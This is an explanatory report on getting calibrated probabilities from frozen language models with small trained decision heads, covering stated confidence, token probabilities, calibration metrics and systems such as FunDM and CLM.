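# Frozen language models with small decision heads, and how their probabilities compare with stated confidence

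## Four ways to get a probability from a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Most people know these models as chatbots, but companies also build them into software that doesn't need prose. A program that sorts support tickets, or checks whether a command is safe to run, needs one of a few known answers and a number for how far to rely on it. A decision head is a small trained component that can supply both by converting the language model's internal numbers into a probability for each allowed answer, without generating text.

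Since at least 2023, researchers have trained classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true, as reviewed in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026). Commercial interest is more recent. On 15 September 2026, the company TypeSafe released Jev, a hosted model that returns only probabilities over listed options. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) counts 28 papers on Jev and similar systems by 24 September. It defines a typed decision model as any system that takes a text and some questions with listed options, and returns a probability for each option instead of free text. OpenAI put its own product for typed answers, the Decisions API, into beta three weeks after Jev's release, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

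There are ways to get a probability from a language model without a decision head, and most are easier to set up.

### One ticket through a model

Suppose a customer writes, "I was charged twice in March and I can't download the invoice." The software adds the question "Which team should handle this?" and three options: A for billing, B for technical support, and C for sales. It gives the model the message, question, and options as one text.

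Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. In most current models, each layer updates a token's vector with information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so the vector for "invoice" soon includes information from "charged twice" as well. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state and is typically a few thousand numbers long. Only the hidden states at the very end of the text can therefore combine the ticket, the question and all three options.

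The model's own last layer, the language-model head, turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

For the ticket, the result might be 0.54 for "A", 0.18 for "B" and 0.08 for "C", with the remaining 0.20 spread over tokens such as "The" that could also begin a reply. To write an answer, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next, so a reply of twenty tokens takes twenty passes.

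### Where the probability can come from

The easiest method is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer, so that it writes "Billing, 90%". This method, called stated confidence, needs only the text of the reply, so it works with any chatbot, and it adds a few tokens. Its weakness is that the model generates the 90 as text, and nothing in the procedure forces that number to match how often the model is right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the models gave high confidence to wrong answers too.

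A developer can also read the token scores at the point where the answer would begin, without having the model write one. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) keeps only the probabilities of the allowed letters and rescales them to add up to one. For the ticket, this gives 0.54 / 0.80 = 0.675 for billing, 0.225 for technical support and 0.10 for sales, all from a single pass. Options with names instead of letters need one more step, because a long name has more tokens and so a lower total probability. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each option's log-probability by its number of tokens.

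Token probabilities are much less useful when the answer is free text. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, but the probability is split between them, so a low probability may only reflect the choice of wording. Terranova and colleagues conclude that in open-ended answers the average token probability tracks fluency more than confidence.

Access is the bigger obstacle, because vendors of the strongest models often withhold token probabilities. OpenAI tells developers migrating to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that the model does not support them. The older GPT-5.2 returns them only with reasoning switched off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request field for them as "ignored" in the interface that lets OpenAI's software call Claude models. The only source for Google's models is a developer's complaint on the company's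 forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none although 2.5 Flash did. Anyone who wants to rely on token probabilities will probably need a model with downloadable weights.

Sampling needs only the model's text output. The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and uses the share of replies that agree as the confidence. If seven replies out of ten name billing, the confidence is 0.7. Ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, and they give confidence only in steps of 0.1. The software must also group free-text replies by meaning before counting them. Agreement measures how repeatable an answer is, so a model that sends the ticket to the wrong team all ten times still gets a confidence of 1.0.

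A trained head, finally, takes a hidden state and bypasses the language-model head. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from labelled examples, such as old tickets where the company knows whether the model's routing was right. Other heads compute a score for each team and use a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. The decision model in the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) works this way and returns all its answers in one pass. Heads require access to hidden states, which in practice means running the model oneself or buying from a vendor who does.

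Decision heads also usually need to be trained on labels of known outcomes, while the other three methods work without labels. But for one of its tasks, choosing among finished runs of an AI agent, *FunDM* (2026) trained a head to copy a prompted language model's verdicts, with no record of which runs had succeeded. The costs below are based on estimates by Lin and colleagues.

| Source of the probability | Access needed | Cost, relative to one run of the model | Labelled examples |
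|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text of the reply | 1 | None |
| Token probability | Token scores | 1 | None |
| Agreement among k samples | Text of the replies | k | None |
| Trained head | Hidden states | About 1 | Usually needed |

A stated percentage or a probe trained on correctness estimates the chance that one particular answer is right, while token probabilities and many heads give a distribution over the options. The usual way to compare them is to take the highest probability in the distribution as the confidence in the chosen answer.

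### Calibration and discrimination

A good confidence score has both calibration and discrimination, though a score can have either one without the other. Calibration means that the scores match how often the answers are right, so 80% of the answers given a score of 80% are right. Discrimination means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

Suppose a model routes ten tickets, six correctly and four wrongly, and three methods each attach a confidence to every routing. The first method gives inflated scores, the second gives every ticket the same score, and the third gives scores that vary from ticket to ticket and aren't inflated, but are still imperfect.

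| Method | Six correct routings | Four wrong routings | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 0.95 for all | 0.85 for all | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Flat | 0.60 for all | 0.60 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Graded | 0.80 for four, 0.40 for two | 0.80 for one, 0.40 for three | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. With ten bins of equal width, the inflated scores fall into two. The six answers at 0.95 were all right, so their gap is 0.05, and the four at 0.85 were all wrong, so their gap is 0.85. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. The flat scores are all 0.60 and six of the ten answers were right, so their ECE is zero. The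 graded scores also have an ECE of zero, because four of the five answers at 0.80 were right and two of the five at 0.40 were right.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. With the inflated scores, the right answer scores higher in all 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 1. With the flat scores, all 24 pairs tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. With the graded scores, the right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

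The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. For the inflated scores, it is (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.85²) / 10 = 0.29. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting its true belief.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a constant that depends only on the overall accuracy (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). Lin and colleagues credit this decomposition to Murphy in 1973. The flat scores have no penalty and no credit, so their Brier score is 0.24. The graded scores have a credit of 0.04. The inflated scores have the largest possible credit, 0.24, but a larger penalty, 0.29.

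The flat method therefore has a better Brier score than the inflated one, although it doesn't help the company choose which tickets to check. The inflated scores are much easier to repair. Anyone who has seen these outcomes can replace 0.95 with 1 and 0.85 with 0, which makes the scores perfect for these ten tickets. This is called recalibration, and it uses labelled examples to fit a simple function to finished scores. It can't help the flat method, because tickets that all have the same score will still share one score after any function is applied. A useless score can look excellent if a report gives only ECE.

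Another problem with ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. With five bins instead of ten, the inflated scores all fall into one bin and their ECE drops from 0.37 to 0.31. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which method scores best.

### Leaving the backbone alone

The pretrained model under a head is called its backbone. A backbone is frozen when training changes only the head's weights.

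The main practical reason to freeze the backbone is that its hidden states then stay the same, so a developer can run 10,000 old tickets through the model just once and save the last hidden state of each. If each state has 2,560 numbers at two bytes apiece, they take up about 51 megabytes in total. A linear probe on these states has 2,561 parameters, compared with billions in the backbone, and an ordinary laptop can train it quickly. Larger heads are not necessarily better. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a head with half a million parameters matched one with 27 million on the kinds of task that both had trained on.

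One backbone can also support many heads. The hidden state used to pick a team may also be useful for judging urgency or detecting an angry customer, and adding a head for one of these tasks cannot make the others worse. The language-model head still works as before, so the same model can also write the reply to the customer.

A small head on a frozen model can only use information that the hidden states already hold in a form it can extract. Many developers therefore adjust the backbone slightly with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to its weight matrices. The decision model in the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* has them. Adapters change the hidden states, so previously saved ones become obsolete. They also make a good result harder to interpret, because the improvement may come from the altered backbone rather than the head.

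### Access or training

Some evidence suggests that probabilities read from inside a model are more reliable than those it states in its text. Terranova and colleagues compared token probabilities, agreement over ten samples and stated percentages on the same multiple-choice questions, 1,000 in each of seven languages, using 23 open model variants with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Token probabilities had the best calibration and stated percentages the worst. Nobody had fitted either of them to the outcomes, so in this setting access to the model's internals gave better calibration without any fitting.

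The comparison is harder to interpret for trained heads. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements by Cacioli on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, in which linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was little better than chance. The models wrote a near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, which is almost the flat method from the ticket example. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that a representation of confidence forms next to the answer before the model writes any number, and that the model retrieves it later when prompted for one. Some information could well get lost between that representation and the written percentage, but the probes also had the advantage of training on labelled answers.

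When a trained head beats stated confidence, some of its advantage may come from information in the hidden states that the model doesn't write down. Some may come from the labels used to train the head. A developer who has labels could also use them to recalibrate the model's stated percentages or to train the model to state better ones.

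## How a small head turns a frozen model into a decision-maker

With a frozen backbone, most of the design work is deciding what text to give the backbone and which of its hidden states to pass to the head. The scoring itself takes a few matrix multiplications. The example is again the ticket about the double charge, which could go to any of three teams.

### From a ticket to three probabilities

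The sizes here come from *FunDM*, whose backbone is Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

The software first writes the ticket, the question and the lettered options into one prompt that ends with "Answer:". The prompt's wording affects accuracy even though the model never writes a reply. On 1,903 held-out questions, the unmodified Qwen3-8B gave the right letter the highest probability 74.4% of the time with a multi-line prompt that explains the task, and 57.0% with a terse one-line prompt. *Zuse* (2026), a decision model for European languages, also escapes the caller's text so that it can't contain the special tokens that mark the parts of the prompt. Otherwise, a customer could write a fake option into a ticket.

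The backbone then processes the prompt once. If the prompt has 120 tokens, each layer outputs a matrix with 120 rows and 4,096 columns.

FunDM stops after layer 24 and keeps four of the 120 rows: one at the end of each option and one at the colon after "Answer". Because each row includes information only from its own token and earlier ones, the row for technical support reflects the ticket, the question and the first two options, but not sales. The row at the colon reflects the whole prompt. FunDM divides each row by its root mean square so that differences in size don't affect the scores.

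Two trained matrices shrink these rows to 128 numbers each. One turns the row at the colon into a "query", and the other turns each option's row into a "key". An option's score is the dot product of its key and the query, divided by the square root of 128.

| Stage | Shape for the ticket |
|---|---|
| Hidden states at layer 24 | 120 × 4,096 |
| Rows kept | 4 × 4,096 |
| Query | 1 × 128 |
| Keys | 3 × 128 |
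| Scores, then probabilities | 3 |

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for billing, 0.9 for technical support and 0.1 for sales. The softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.10. Many systems, including *Zuse*, first divide the scores by a single number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 2 would lower billing to 0.51 and raise the other two, without changing their order.

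The head consists only of the two matrices, which have 2 × 128 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 weights in total. A fourth team would add a fourth key and score, but no new weights.

### Ways to score an option

Other systems differ mainly in which hidden states they use and how they turn those states into scores. In the formulas below, $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, $c_k$ is the hidden state at the end of option $k$, and $z_k$ is that option's score.

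The plainest readout is a linear layer on one vector, with a separate row of weights for each answer:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Liquid AI's recipe *Multi-head decision layer* runs a frozen model with 350 million parameters once per request, averages the hidden states over all tokens, and feeds the average to 14 heads, including one for intent with 24 classes and one for risk with four. Together, the heads and an optional shared adapter take up 22.9 MB. The averaging has to be identical in training and in use. Liquid AI had to retrain everything after the software used the last token's state instead of the average, a mismatch that ruined accuracy.

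A linear layer of this kind has one row of weights for each answer, so adding a new team requires a new row and labelled tickets to train it. A probe for correctness doesn't need a new row for each new answer, because its two outcomes, right and wrong, stay the same whatever question and candidate answer the prompt contains.

Reading the language model's own letter scores adds no new weights. The language-model head already has a row of weights for each token, and the readout uses only the rows $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$ for the option letters:

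$$z_k = u_{\text{letter}(k)} \cdot h$$

The readout works with new options because each letter is only a placeholder that the prompt defines. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this readout to untuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The untuned models already reached 76% to 97% of the accuracy they had after training for such decisions, and the gain from that training shrank from 15.8 to 2.3 percentage points as the models grew.

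A developer can also copy the letter rows and train the copies. Decision 3.0, an open model from the vLLM Semantic Router project, has 255 such rows. The prompt still defines each letter, so the developer can still add new options, up to the number of rows. But Chen and colleagues found that training only the letter rows on a frozen backbone recovered almost none of the gain from full decision training. Low-rank adapters with under 0.5% as many parameters as the backbone did recover it, so the improvement seems to have required changing the hidden states.

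FunDM's readout is a query-key head, also called bilinear because the score is linear in each of two vectors:

$$z_k = \frac{(W_Q h)\cdot(W_K c_k)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and keys, 128 in FunDM. Decision 1.0 and 2.0 add a small neural network that takes both vectors and outputs a correction, which can capture patterns that a dot product misses. A query-key head accepts new options because $c_k$ is computed from the option's text. The same matrix $W_K$ applies to every option, regardless of its text or position in the list.

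A cosine head also compares two projected vectors, but ignores their lengths:

$$z_k = s \cdot \cos(W_Q q,\, W_O c_k)$$

In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, $q$ is the hidden state at the end of the question and $s$ is a learned scale with a maximum of 100. (The head also learns a weight for each dimension, so it computes an exact cosine only at the start of training.) Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the scale determines how confident the head can be. With a scale of 10, cosines of 0.50, 0.39 and 0.31 give the same probabilities as before, about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.10. With a scale of 20, the probability of billing rises to 0.88. The head uses the text of new options to add them, as the query-key head does.

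The largest readout in that comparison is the head of Clef, Cloudflare's open decision model. It uses the hidden states of all tokens in the prompt. For each option, it computes a weighted average of those states, giving more weight to the tokens that match the option. Leaving out some learned projections, this step, called cross-attention, is

$$e_k = \sum_t a_{kt}\, m_t, \qquad a_{kt} = \frac{e^{o_k\cdot m_t/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{t'} e^{o_k\cdot m_{t'}/\sqrt{d}}}$$

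where $o_k$ is the option's vector and $m_t$ is the projected state of token $t$. For the billing option, most of the weight might go to "charged twice". Four more layers pass information between the questions in the prompt. The final score also includes a term for how well the language-model head's rows for the option's own words match the question. Clef's head can therefore score a new option from both its hidden states and its vocabulary.

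*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* built versions of five of these readouts for Qwen3-0.6B, whose hidden states each have 1,024 numbers. This report adds the linear layer for comparison.

| Readout | Hidden states used | New parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | One vector | 1,025 per answer |
| Model's own letter scores | End of prompt | 0 |
| Learned letter rows | End of prompt | 0.26 million |
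| Query-key, with correction | Each option and end of prompt | 1.05 million |
| Cosine | Each option and end of question | 0.53 million |
| Cross-attention | All tokens | 27.3 million |

Each of the five models also trained low-rank adapters, so the hidden states weren't strictly frozen.

A head that can score a new option will score it well only if it has learned to use descriptions in general, and varied training helps with that. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) trained a small encoder and its head to route documents to units of fictitious organisations, using the units' descriptions. On organisation charts unseen in training, the model performed well above a word-matching baseline. They trained the encoder's layers too, so the result doesn't show that a head alone could learn this.

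### Older relatives

Classifiers on top of pretrained language models are older than chatbots. BERT, which Google released in 2018, adds a special token to the start of a text. Developers train a linear layer on that token's final hidden state, usually along with the rest of the model. This layer has a fixed list of classes. For multiple-choice questions, BERT instead pairs the context with each option and scores each pair with the same linear layer, so the options can change from question to question.

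Zero-shot classifiers avoid fixed classes by turning each label into a sentence, such as "This message is about billing", and estimating whether the text implies it. Rerankers in search engines work similarly. Qwen3-Reranker, for example, takes a query and a document and outputs yes or no for whether the document is relevant. Reward models, which AI companies use to train chatbots, replace the language-model head with a layer that outputs a single number for a whole reply. Training usually raises this number for replies that people preferred and lowers it for those they rejected.

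*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) groups all of these with Jev and its imitators under "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Roitman adds that the research communities involved don't necessarily see themselves as one field. The newer systems combine features that already existed separately: a general-purpose language model as the backbone, options supplied with each request, and an output probability for each option.

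### FunDM, a head without answer labels

*FunDM* trained its head by distillation, with the full Qwen3-8B model as the teacher. For each training question, it recorded the probabilities the model gave the option letters after running all 36 layers and its language-model head, then trained the small head to reproduce them from the hidden states at layer 24. The training data came from 38,067 science and medical questions, about half of them with extra wrong options borrowed from other questions. Saving the probabilities and hidden states took about 16 minutes on a desktop machine, and training a head took under 30 seconds.

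Neither training the head nor choosing its best version used labels (the correct answers). But labels did help to pick the prompt, which raised the teacher's accuracy by 17 percentage points.

A larger version, FunDM+1T, has 5.38 million parameters. It adds one transformer layer inside the head that lets information flow in both directions between the four selected rows. The row for billing can then include information about sales, which comes later in the prompt. The eight benchmarks used to test both heads and the full model cover exam questions, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension.

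| Benchmark | FunDM | FunDM+1T | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.426 | 0.443 | 0.451 |
| MMLU | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.706 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.856 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| PIQA | 0.849 | 0.856 | 0.854 |
| HellaSwag | 0.833 | 0.840 | 0.827 |
| WinoGrande | 0.682 | 0.680 | 0.696 |
| BoolQ | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| Mean | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.757 |

The heads reached 98.7% and 99.2% of the full model's average accuracy, but their answers matched the full model's about 88% of the time on average, and about 75% of the time on MMLU-Pro, the hardest of the eight benchmarks for the full model.

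The choice of layer matters a lot up to about layer 24. The smaller head's average accuracy was 0.579 at layer 16 and 0.708 at layer 20. After layer 24 it barely rose, and was 0.756 at layer 28 and 0.753 at layer 32. So by two-thirds of the way through the model, the hidden states hold most of the information the model will use to choose a letter, in a form that two small matrices can extract.

FunDM is faster than the full model, probably almost entirely because it runs 24 layers instead of 36. On 500 MMLU-Pro questions, it answered 38.4 per second against 24.5 for the full model, or 1.57 times as many. The delay for a single question fell from 93.7 to 57.6 milliseconds, and peak memory fell from 20.5 to 13.8 GiB. Skipping those 12 layers should by itself make a model 1.5 times as fast, and *FunDM* measured that same speedup in a separate test over all eight benchmarks. Replacing the language-model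 head probably contributes very little.

#### Choosing among coding attempts

The second use was to pick the best of several attempts by an AI coding agent. The test had 100 software tasks with 799 recorded runs, about eight per task, and every task had both passing and failing runs. The full Qwen3-8B acted as the judge, using the task and the end of each run to estimate the probability that the final code would pass hidden tests. Heads trained on the judge's probabilities for 1,600 other runs then ranked the test runs.

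Picking a run at random solves 54.9 tasks on average. The judge solved 74, FunDM 74.6 and FunDM+1T 74.4, with the heads' figures averaged over five training runs. The 95% interval for FunDM+1T is from 8.0 fewer tasks solved than the judge to 8.8 more, so the test is too small to show which is better.

The judge's probabilities were useful for ranking runs but too high. It answered yes for 94% of the runs, although only about 55% passed, and it gave its top choice in every task a probability above 0.999. Its within-task AUROC was still 0.760, compared with 0.765 for FunDM. A head that copies a teacher's probabilities has no obvious way to correct such overconfidence, because its training doesn't include the outcomes.

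#### What the head should copy

*FunDM* also kept the prompt, the layer and the head the same and changed only the training target.

| Training target | FunDM | FunDM+1T |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.713 | 0.734 |
| Full model's top choice | 0.735 | 0.740 |
| Full model's probabilities | 0.747 | 0.751 |

These accuracies are averages over the eight benchmarks and three training runs. Both heads did worst when trained on the correct answers. One likely reason is that a label marks only one option, whereas the full model's probabilities also indicate how plausible the others are. Another is that some correct answers depend on information the model hasn't learned, so training on them could teach the head patterns that don't generalize to other questions.

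The experiment separates the effect of access to the backbone from the effect of training on labels more cleanly than most. The head never trained on correct answers, so almost all of its accuracy must come from the backbone. But *FunDM* compared the head with the same model's token probabilities, which the head roughly matches, and didn't test stated confidence.

FunDM+1T had a lower negative log-likelihood than its teacher on six of the eight benchmarks (1.98 against 2.22 on MMLU-Pro). This measure penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. FunDM+1T may have done better because it copies its teacher imperfectly, which makes its probabilities less extreme when the teacher is wrong.

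Heads with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. In another test on MMLU-Pro, three kinds of head trained on correct answers had accuracies between 0.304 and 0.331, but their expected calibration error ranged from 0.067 to 0.194.

### CLM and the cost of separate reading

Contrastive Language Models, or CLM, use the same frozen Qwen3-8B in a different way. According to *CLM(Contrastive LM)* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, the developers announced the system on 23 September 2026, eight days after Jev, and reported shorter delays than Jev's in games and tool selection.

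CLM never puts the question and the options in the same prompt. It runs the backbone on the ticket and question, and then separately on "Billing", "Technical support" and "Sales". One small network maps the last hidden state of the ticket and question to a vector $s$ of 512 numbers, and another maps each option to a vector $a_k$ of the same length. The score is their cosine times a learned scale $\sigma$. During training, each situation $i$ in a batch has a correct option $a_i$, and the options $a_j$ of the other situations serve as wrong answers:

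$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{\sigma \cos(s_i, a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\sigma \cos(s_i, a_j)}}$$

The loss falls as the correct pair's cosine rises above the others. This is called contrastive training, and it gives CLM its name.

The main advantage is that option vectors can be reused. If the company always has the same three teams, it can compute their vectors once, and each new ticket takes one pass over the ticket and question alone. In one of *FunDM*'s tests, with all option vectors computed in advance, CLM answered 31.7 MMLU-Pro questions per second, compared with 21.0 for FunDM and 14.0 for the full model. In a different test, with new options for every question and nothing computed in advance, CLM answered 16.8 questions per second and FunDM answered 38.4.

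CLM was much less accurate on the eight benchmarks, averaging 0.443 as released and 0.464 after further training on FunDM's questions. Heads of the same shape trained from scratch averaged 0.357. In the coding-agent test, CLM solved 44.0 tasks as released, fewer than random choice, and 58.2 after training on the 200 tasks that FunDM had used. The inputs and training target also differed in the coding comparison, so separate reading may explain only part of the gap.

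Processing the question and options separately is a handicap because an option's vector is the same for every question. That may be enough for "Billing", which resembles a ticket about charges. But the vector for "12" can't reflect whether 12 is the right answer, and the vector for "both of them" can't reflect which two things "them" refers to. The only comparison between question and option is the cosine between two short vectors. When they share a prompt, every layer after the first few can use the question while processing the option.

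*FunDM* tested this on MMLU-Pro by training three kinds of head on correct answers, with the backbone given the text in three ways.

| Text given to the backbone | Query-key head | With a transformer layer | CLM-shaped head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options separately | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.163 |
| Question with one option at a time | 0.342 | 0.366 | 0.369 |
| Question with all options | 0.317 | 0.332 | 0.327 |

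Accuracy roughly doubled for every head when the model read the question and an option together instead of separately. Reading the question with all the options at once gave slightly lower accuracy than reading it with one option at a time, so the gain didn't come from including the competing options. The separate condition also used CLM's own method of extracting hidden states, which may account for some of its low score.

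Presenting the options in a single list took 180 tokens per question, while presenting them one at a time took 842 tokens over 10.5 passes because each pass repeats the question. *LightDecision-1* (2026), whose backbone is trained rather than frozen, avoids most of that repetition by processing the shared text once, saving the intermediate results, and continuing from them separately for each option. With a shared text of $L$ tokens and $K$ options of lengths $C_1, \dots, C_K$, this reduces the number of tokens to process from $KL + \sum_i C_i$ to $L + \sum_i C_i$. A 400-token ticket with three 10-token options then requires 430 tokens instead of 1,230.

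*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) tests separate reading with more careful preparation. Mantha trained CLM-style heads on three strictly frozen models, using 134,416 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Two small models initially scored about 33% on 3,842 held-out questions, compared with 25% for guessing and 28% for always choosing the option that was most often correct in training.

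Mantha then wrapped each text in a prompt asking for a one-word summary, drew hidden states from several layers, and trained the heads more slowly. Accuracy rose to about 42% for the small models and 46% for Qwen3-8B. Pairing questions with the options of other questions brought accuracy back to chance, which confirms that the heads used the question. Questions containing words such as "except" or "not" remained hard, and Qwen3-8B got 35% of them right, compared with 49% of the rest. The method looks for the option most similar to the question, so it is poorly suited to finding the one that doesn't belong.

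CLM did better on the kind of data its developers built it for. They published vectors from 151 coding-agent runs on 38 tasks, and CLM's head picked a passing run for 31 of the tasks. FunDM-style heads trained on the same separate vectors did so for 30.2 and 29.4 tasks, and random choice for 28.0. Only 13 of the tasks had both passing and failing runs, so a lead of one task is weak evidence.

CLM's vectors can also be more useful than its answers. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, gave CLM text descriptions of Windows programs and asked whether each was malware. Its answers had an AUROC of about 0.72. New heads trained on labelled programs, using CLM's vectors for the same text, reached 0.994. The vectors evidently contained much more information about malware than CLM's answer to a single question reflected. But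 they also trained a classifier on summary facts about each program, such as its imports and capabilities, and it reached 0.990. Training on labelled examples could therefore achieve most of the improvement over CLM's own answers without using the language model's hidden states.

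## Which design choices matter: the head, the backbone and fine-tuning

The decision models that followed Jev all differ in their heads, backbones and training data, so their published scores don't show which difference made one model better than another. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* varied only the head. It trained its five heads on Qwen3-0.6B with the same 15 public English datasets, recipe and random seed, and tuned only the learning rate separately for each head. The training tasks include sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and checking whether a passage answers a question. It also tested each model on unfamiliar tasks from five other datasets.

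### Five heads on one backbone

| Readout | New parameters | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Accuracy, new datasets | ECE, familiar | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.53 million | 82.0% | 78.0% | 0.033 | 0.060 |
| Cross-attention (Clef) | 27.3 million | 81.9% | 76.1% | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| Query-key, with correction | 1.05 million | 82.0% | 76.5% | 0.034 | 0.070 |
| Learned letter rows | 0.26 million | 81.3% | 76.4% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
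| Model's own letter scores | 0 | 81.6% | 79.4% | 0.033 | 0.063 |

On familiar datasets, all five are within 0.7 percentage points of each other, less than the one-point margin the experimenters had chosen in advance for calling two models tied. Clef's head takes about twice as long per text as the cosine head (13.6 milliseconds against 6.4), with no gain in accuracy.

The readouts differed slightly more on the new datasets, and the readout with no new parameters did best. Its lead over the cosine head came entirely from Belebele, a reading test with options A to D, where it scored 76.1% against 66.3%. Its score fell to 67.4% when the options had lowercase letters instead of capitals, and to 59.3% when they had symbols. This readout probably benefits from the many lettered multiple-choice questions in the backbone's pretraining data.

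Each model was trained only once, so a gap of a point or two on the new datasets could be due to chance. Retraining can change scores a lot. In *Our Own Jev*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained a 2-billion-parameter model on a later version of its training data, and its accuracy on 111 hard questions rose from 61.3% to 73.0%. The two runs differed in more than the random seed, but they used the same backbone and type of readout.

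The calibration errors in the table were measured after recalibration. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* fitted one temperature for each model and another for each type of question (yes/no, choice or score), using spare questions from the familiar datasets. This worked equally well for every head on those datasets, but calibration error was roughly twice as large on the new ones. Questions of the same type share a temperature, so this method can't correct a model that is too confident on one dataset and not confident enough on another.

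Like Weng and colleagues, *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* calls a backbone frozen even when it has low-rank adapters, because its original weights stay the same. In the five-head comparison, the adapters may have adjusted the hidden states to suit each head, which would hide differences between the heads. In *FunDM*, where the hidden states were fixed, the larger of two heads was 2.1 points more accurate when both were trained on correct answers.

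One prompt can include several questions about a text, such as a ticket's team, its urgency and whether the customer is angry. With the same cosine head, putting all the questions in one prompt was as accurate as using a separate prompt for each, and it made training 2.5 times as fast and answering 1.6 times as fast. However, each question can then influence the ones after it. A 27-billion-parameter model built this way scored only 25.8 out of 100 on a test of whether its answers stay the same when the questions change order, even after training with shuffled questions.

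### A new head or the language model's own

The new head tied with the language model's own letter scores, which suggests that a new head may not be necessary. Other experiments have compared the two more directly.

Tang and Zheng describe two of these in their review. In *Visual Jev* (2026), Yu and Yao trained a model that reads images and text, once with a dedicated head and once with its ordinary language-model head. Both versions used the same backbone, data and training budget, and both had an average accuracy of 0.761. A head with a fixed slot for each option, trained on at most four options, did much worse when given eight.

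In *Open-Jev Judgments on CallScreenBench* (2026), Ren, Zewde and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to recognise scam calls. They trained one version to write its answer, and the probabilities of its label tokens had an AUROC of 0.950. They trained another with a loss on the probabilities of the allowed answers, and it reached 0.972 in a single training run. An ensemble of three such runs reached 0.974, but even its lead over the first version wasn't statistically significant. After temperature scaling, both methods had a calibration error of 0.050. Both versions take the final probability from label tokens, so the experiment compares training methods more than heads.

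Zhou, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *From Text Decisions to Pixels*, compared two ways of getting an answer from a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters, keeping its weights fixed. They either let the model write its answer or took the option letter with the highest probability. On 3,669 photos of pets, the two methods always agreed, both before and after adapters were trained. On 2,017 science questions with images, the adapted model wrote an invalid answer 55 times, usually a letter that wasn't among the options. The most probable option letter was correct in 38 of those cases, which raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.8%. The two methods agreed whenever the written answer was valid.

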